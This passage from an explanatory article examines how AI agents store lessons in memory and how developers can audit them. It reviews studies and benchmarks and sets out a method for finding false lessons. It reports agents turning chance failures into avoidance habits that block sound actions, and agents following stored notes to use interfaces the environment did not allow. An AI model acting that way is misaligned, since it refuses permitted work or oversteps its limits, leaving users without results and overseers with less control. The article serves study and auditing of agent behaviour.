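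In one of their examples, a temporary fault led to a lasting habit. The map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and ignores roads. This occasionally produced the right answer, and the agent saved the method to memory. The earlier the method was saved, the more often the agent later retrieved it for tasks it was supposed to solve with the site's route finder.

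Other notes recommended actions that the environment didn't allow, such as using programming interfaces or asking the user for confirmation when nobody was there to answer. Ye and colleagues warn that a note to ask for confirmation can leave an agent waiting until its time runs out. They then gave the lesson-writing model the scoring criteria, the error messages from failed clicks and a clearer description of the environment. This recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, so missing information was only part of the problem.

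### Whether agents use the lessons they store

An agent can also seem restrained because it ignores its notes. If it writes "Ellery is unreliable" after a chance failure and then uses Ellery anyway, a tester who looks only at its choices won't notice the false lesson.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems with 13 models to see how much agents depend on what they store. They removed the stored text, altered important details in it, or replaced it with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols. On most tasks other than knowledge questions, agents did much worse without intact, relevant records of successful runs. Written lessons had much less effect.

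ReasoningBank gives the agent only written lessons, so its results can't be due to full records overshadowing them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on four groups of WebArena tasks, removing the lessons lowered the success rate in every group, but replacing them with symbols such as "%$#&" made almost no difference. Some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having text in the prompt, whatever it contained.

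This seems to conflict with Nakayashiki's experiment, in which swapping the lesson for one from the opposite outcome almost eliminated the wrong choices, and with *The Memory Trap*, in which notes led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to skip necessary questions. But those experiments measured a single choice that the note directly addressed. Zhao and colleagues mostly measured success on whole tasks, where a general lesson may have little effect on the result. Averages can also hide opposite effects, as they did in the retraining tests described earlier.

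Zhao and colleagues did find lessons that changed behaviour for the worse. They examined tasks that the agent solved without lessons but failed with them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on shopping tasks, they attributed 45% of these failures to distraction from the goal, 32% to incorrect assumptions taken from the lessons and 23% to conclusions drawn too early. Some of these failures may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

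Agents may tend to disregard vague advice but follow a note that names the choice they face, which would reconcile the results. If so, "be careful with export tools" would have little effect, while "use Zanric first" could change the agent's choice every night. A tester should therefore check what the agent wrote, whether the harness retrieved it, and what the agent did next.

### What current benchmarks leave out

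Three recent benchmarks test whether AI systems learn from experience, but all of them mainly measure missed lessons.

For *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,821 recordings of agents making mistakes in games, household tasks, shopping and travel planning. They first asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether something went wrong, where, and why. Both models noticed a problem in about 94% of recordings, but each got all three answers right in fewer than 30%. They kept a recording only if it added a new mistake to the collection, so a model can probably do well on the first question by always answering that something went wrong.

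Huang and colleagues then showed an agent one relevant failure and up to nine unrelated recordings, and placed it just before the point where it could make a similar mistake. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided repeating the mistake in 48.5% of cases when the model had fully understood the original failure, and in 37.3% otherwise. They forgot early lessons as the number of unrelated recordings grew. In text adventure games, every memory method scored below the agent without memory when the only recording shown came from a different game.

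BenchTrace can therefore detect some overgeneralization, but it has no cases where a sound action failed by chance and the agent should repeat it.

*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng et al., 2026) tests whether models change their behaviour without a reminder. In a third of the 300 items, a cue such as a file type repeatedly leads to a bad result. After two exchanges about something else, the cue returns, and the model passes if its first response avoids the danger. Among 17 models, the best overall score was 65.3%, and models did far worse at learning to hold back an action (17.6%) than at learning a preference (75.0%). Avoidance is a reasonable response to repeated harm, but because it is always the right answer in the cue items, a model that avoided everything after one bad result would also do well on them.

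*Continual-ARC* (2026) uses puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle returns with a new input in a separate conversation, so the agent can save effort only by keeping something useful. A failed attempt counts as using its full budget. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent, reports on three agent harnesses running GPT-6 Luna. One never created its long-term store in 600 sessions, and another never moved anything into long-term memory. Both would score perfectly if they were judged only by their false-lesson rate.

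The third harness loaded its saved skills almost every time a puzzle returned, but they contained only general advice and saved no effort. When the instruction changed to storing one program per puzzle and checking it against the examples, all three harnesses saved effort on returning puzzles, but none improved on puzzles it hadn't seen. Continual-ARC is a good test of whether an agent keeps anything useful. But its puzzles follow fixed rules, so a wrong answer never comes from a temporary fault, as a 503 error can.

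Phantom Guardrails comes closer to measuring both errors because it includes cases with and without a real violation. But its real violations are labeled "illegal", so they are much easier to recognize than a broken Ellery.

### Auditing a deployed agent

A developer can check whether the lessons already in an agent's memory are sound by auditing the memory directly, using a copy of the agent in a test environment. Benchmarks can't measure whether those lessons are sound.

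The auditor starts with a random sample of lessons and adds any that govern serious actions. If 12 of 60 randomly sampled lessons turn out to be false, the share of false lessons in the whole store is probably between 12% and 32%. This share differs from the false-lesson rate, which is the share of chance failures that the agent learned from. In the earlier example with 1,000 failures, Agent A learned from only 10% of chance failures, but 53% of its lessons were false.

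The auditor then traces each lesson to the run behind it and checks whether the record supports the stated cause and scope. For "Ellery is unreliable", the record might contain a single 503 after 202 successes in 240 runs. A lesson with no traceable source should count as untested. In Anthropic's Pokémon experiment, Claude had a wrong note about which side of a mountain a building was on, and it kept going the wrong way. According to *Told what to keep, they keep it*, an offline review compared the note with the session transcript and corrected it.

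The retrieval log shows whether the lesson reached the agent. Lorica describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every returning puzzle but retrieved the right one on only 40 of 154 returns. Removing a lesson that the agent never sees won't change anything, and the auditor could mistake this for evidence that the lesson is harmless.

For lessons that reach the agent, the auditor runs copies of the agent with and without the lesson from the same starting states. The copy without it should get an irrelevant note of similar length, because Zhao and colleagues found that even meaningless text can affect results. If the lesson could influence later notes, the auditor should also test the copies on several sequences of tasks in different orders.

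Recording the agent's choices as well as the outcomes greatly reduces the number of runs the audit needs. Suppose Ellery is healthy and a note raises the chance that the agent tries Zanric first from 5% to 50%. By the earlier formula for testing lessons, about a dozen runs in each group would usually be enough to detect the change in choices. The success rate would fall only from 83% to 72%, and detecting that would take about 230 runs in each group.

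Removing one note may have no effect if another gives the same advice, so the auditor should also remove duplicates and any notes based on the lesson. Lorica recommends comparing the agent with an identical copy whose memory is wiped between tasks, and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. That comparison measures the value of the whole memory, while removing lessons one at a time shows which ones help or hurt.

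Stored lessons don't show which lessons the agent missed, so the auditor also has to sample failed runs that produced no lesson and check whether the same failures happened again. Real failures seldom come with a reliable label, so the developer should also give the test copy simulated failures with known causes, some due to chance and some that reveal a real problem. Only these simulations can reliably measure both how often the agent draws a lesson from a chance failure and how often it misses a lesson it should have drawn.

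Some sound lessons will make no difference in an ordinary audit. If the agent has learned to ask before deleting live data, removing that lesson will change its behavior only when a test task gives it a reason to delete some. The auditor should create that situation in the test environment before deciding that the lesson is useless.
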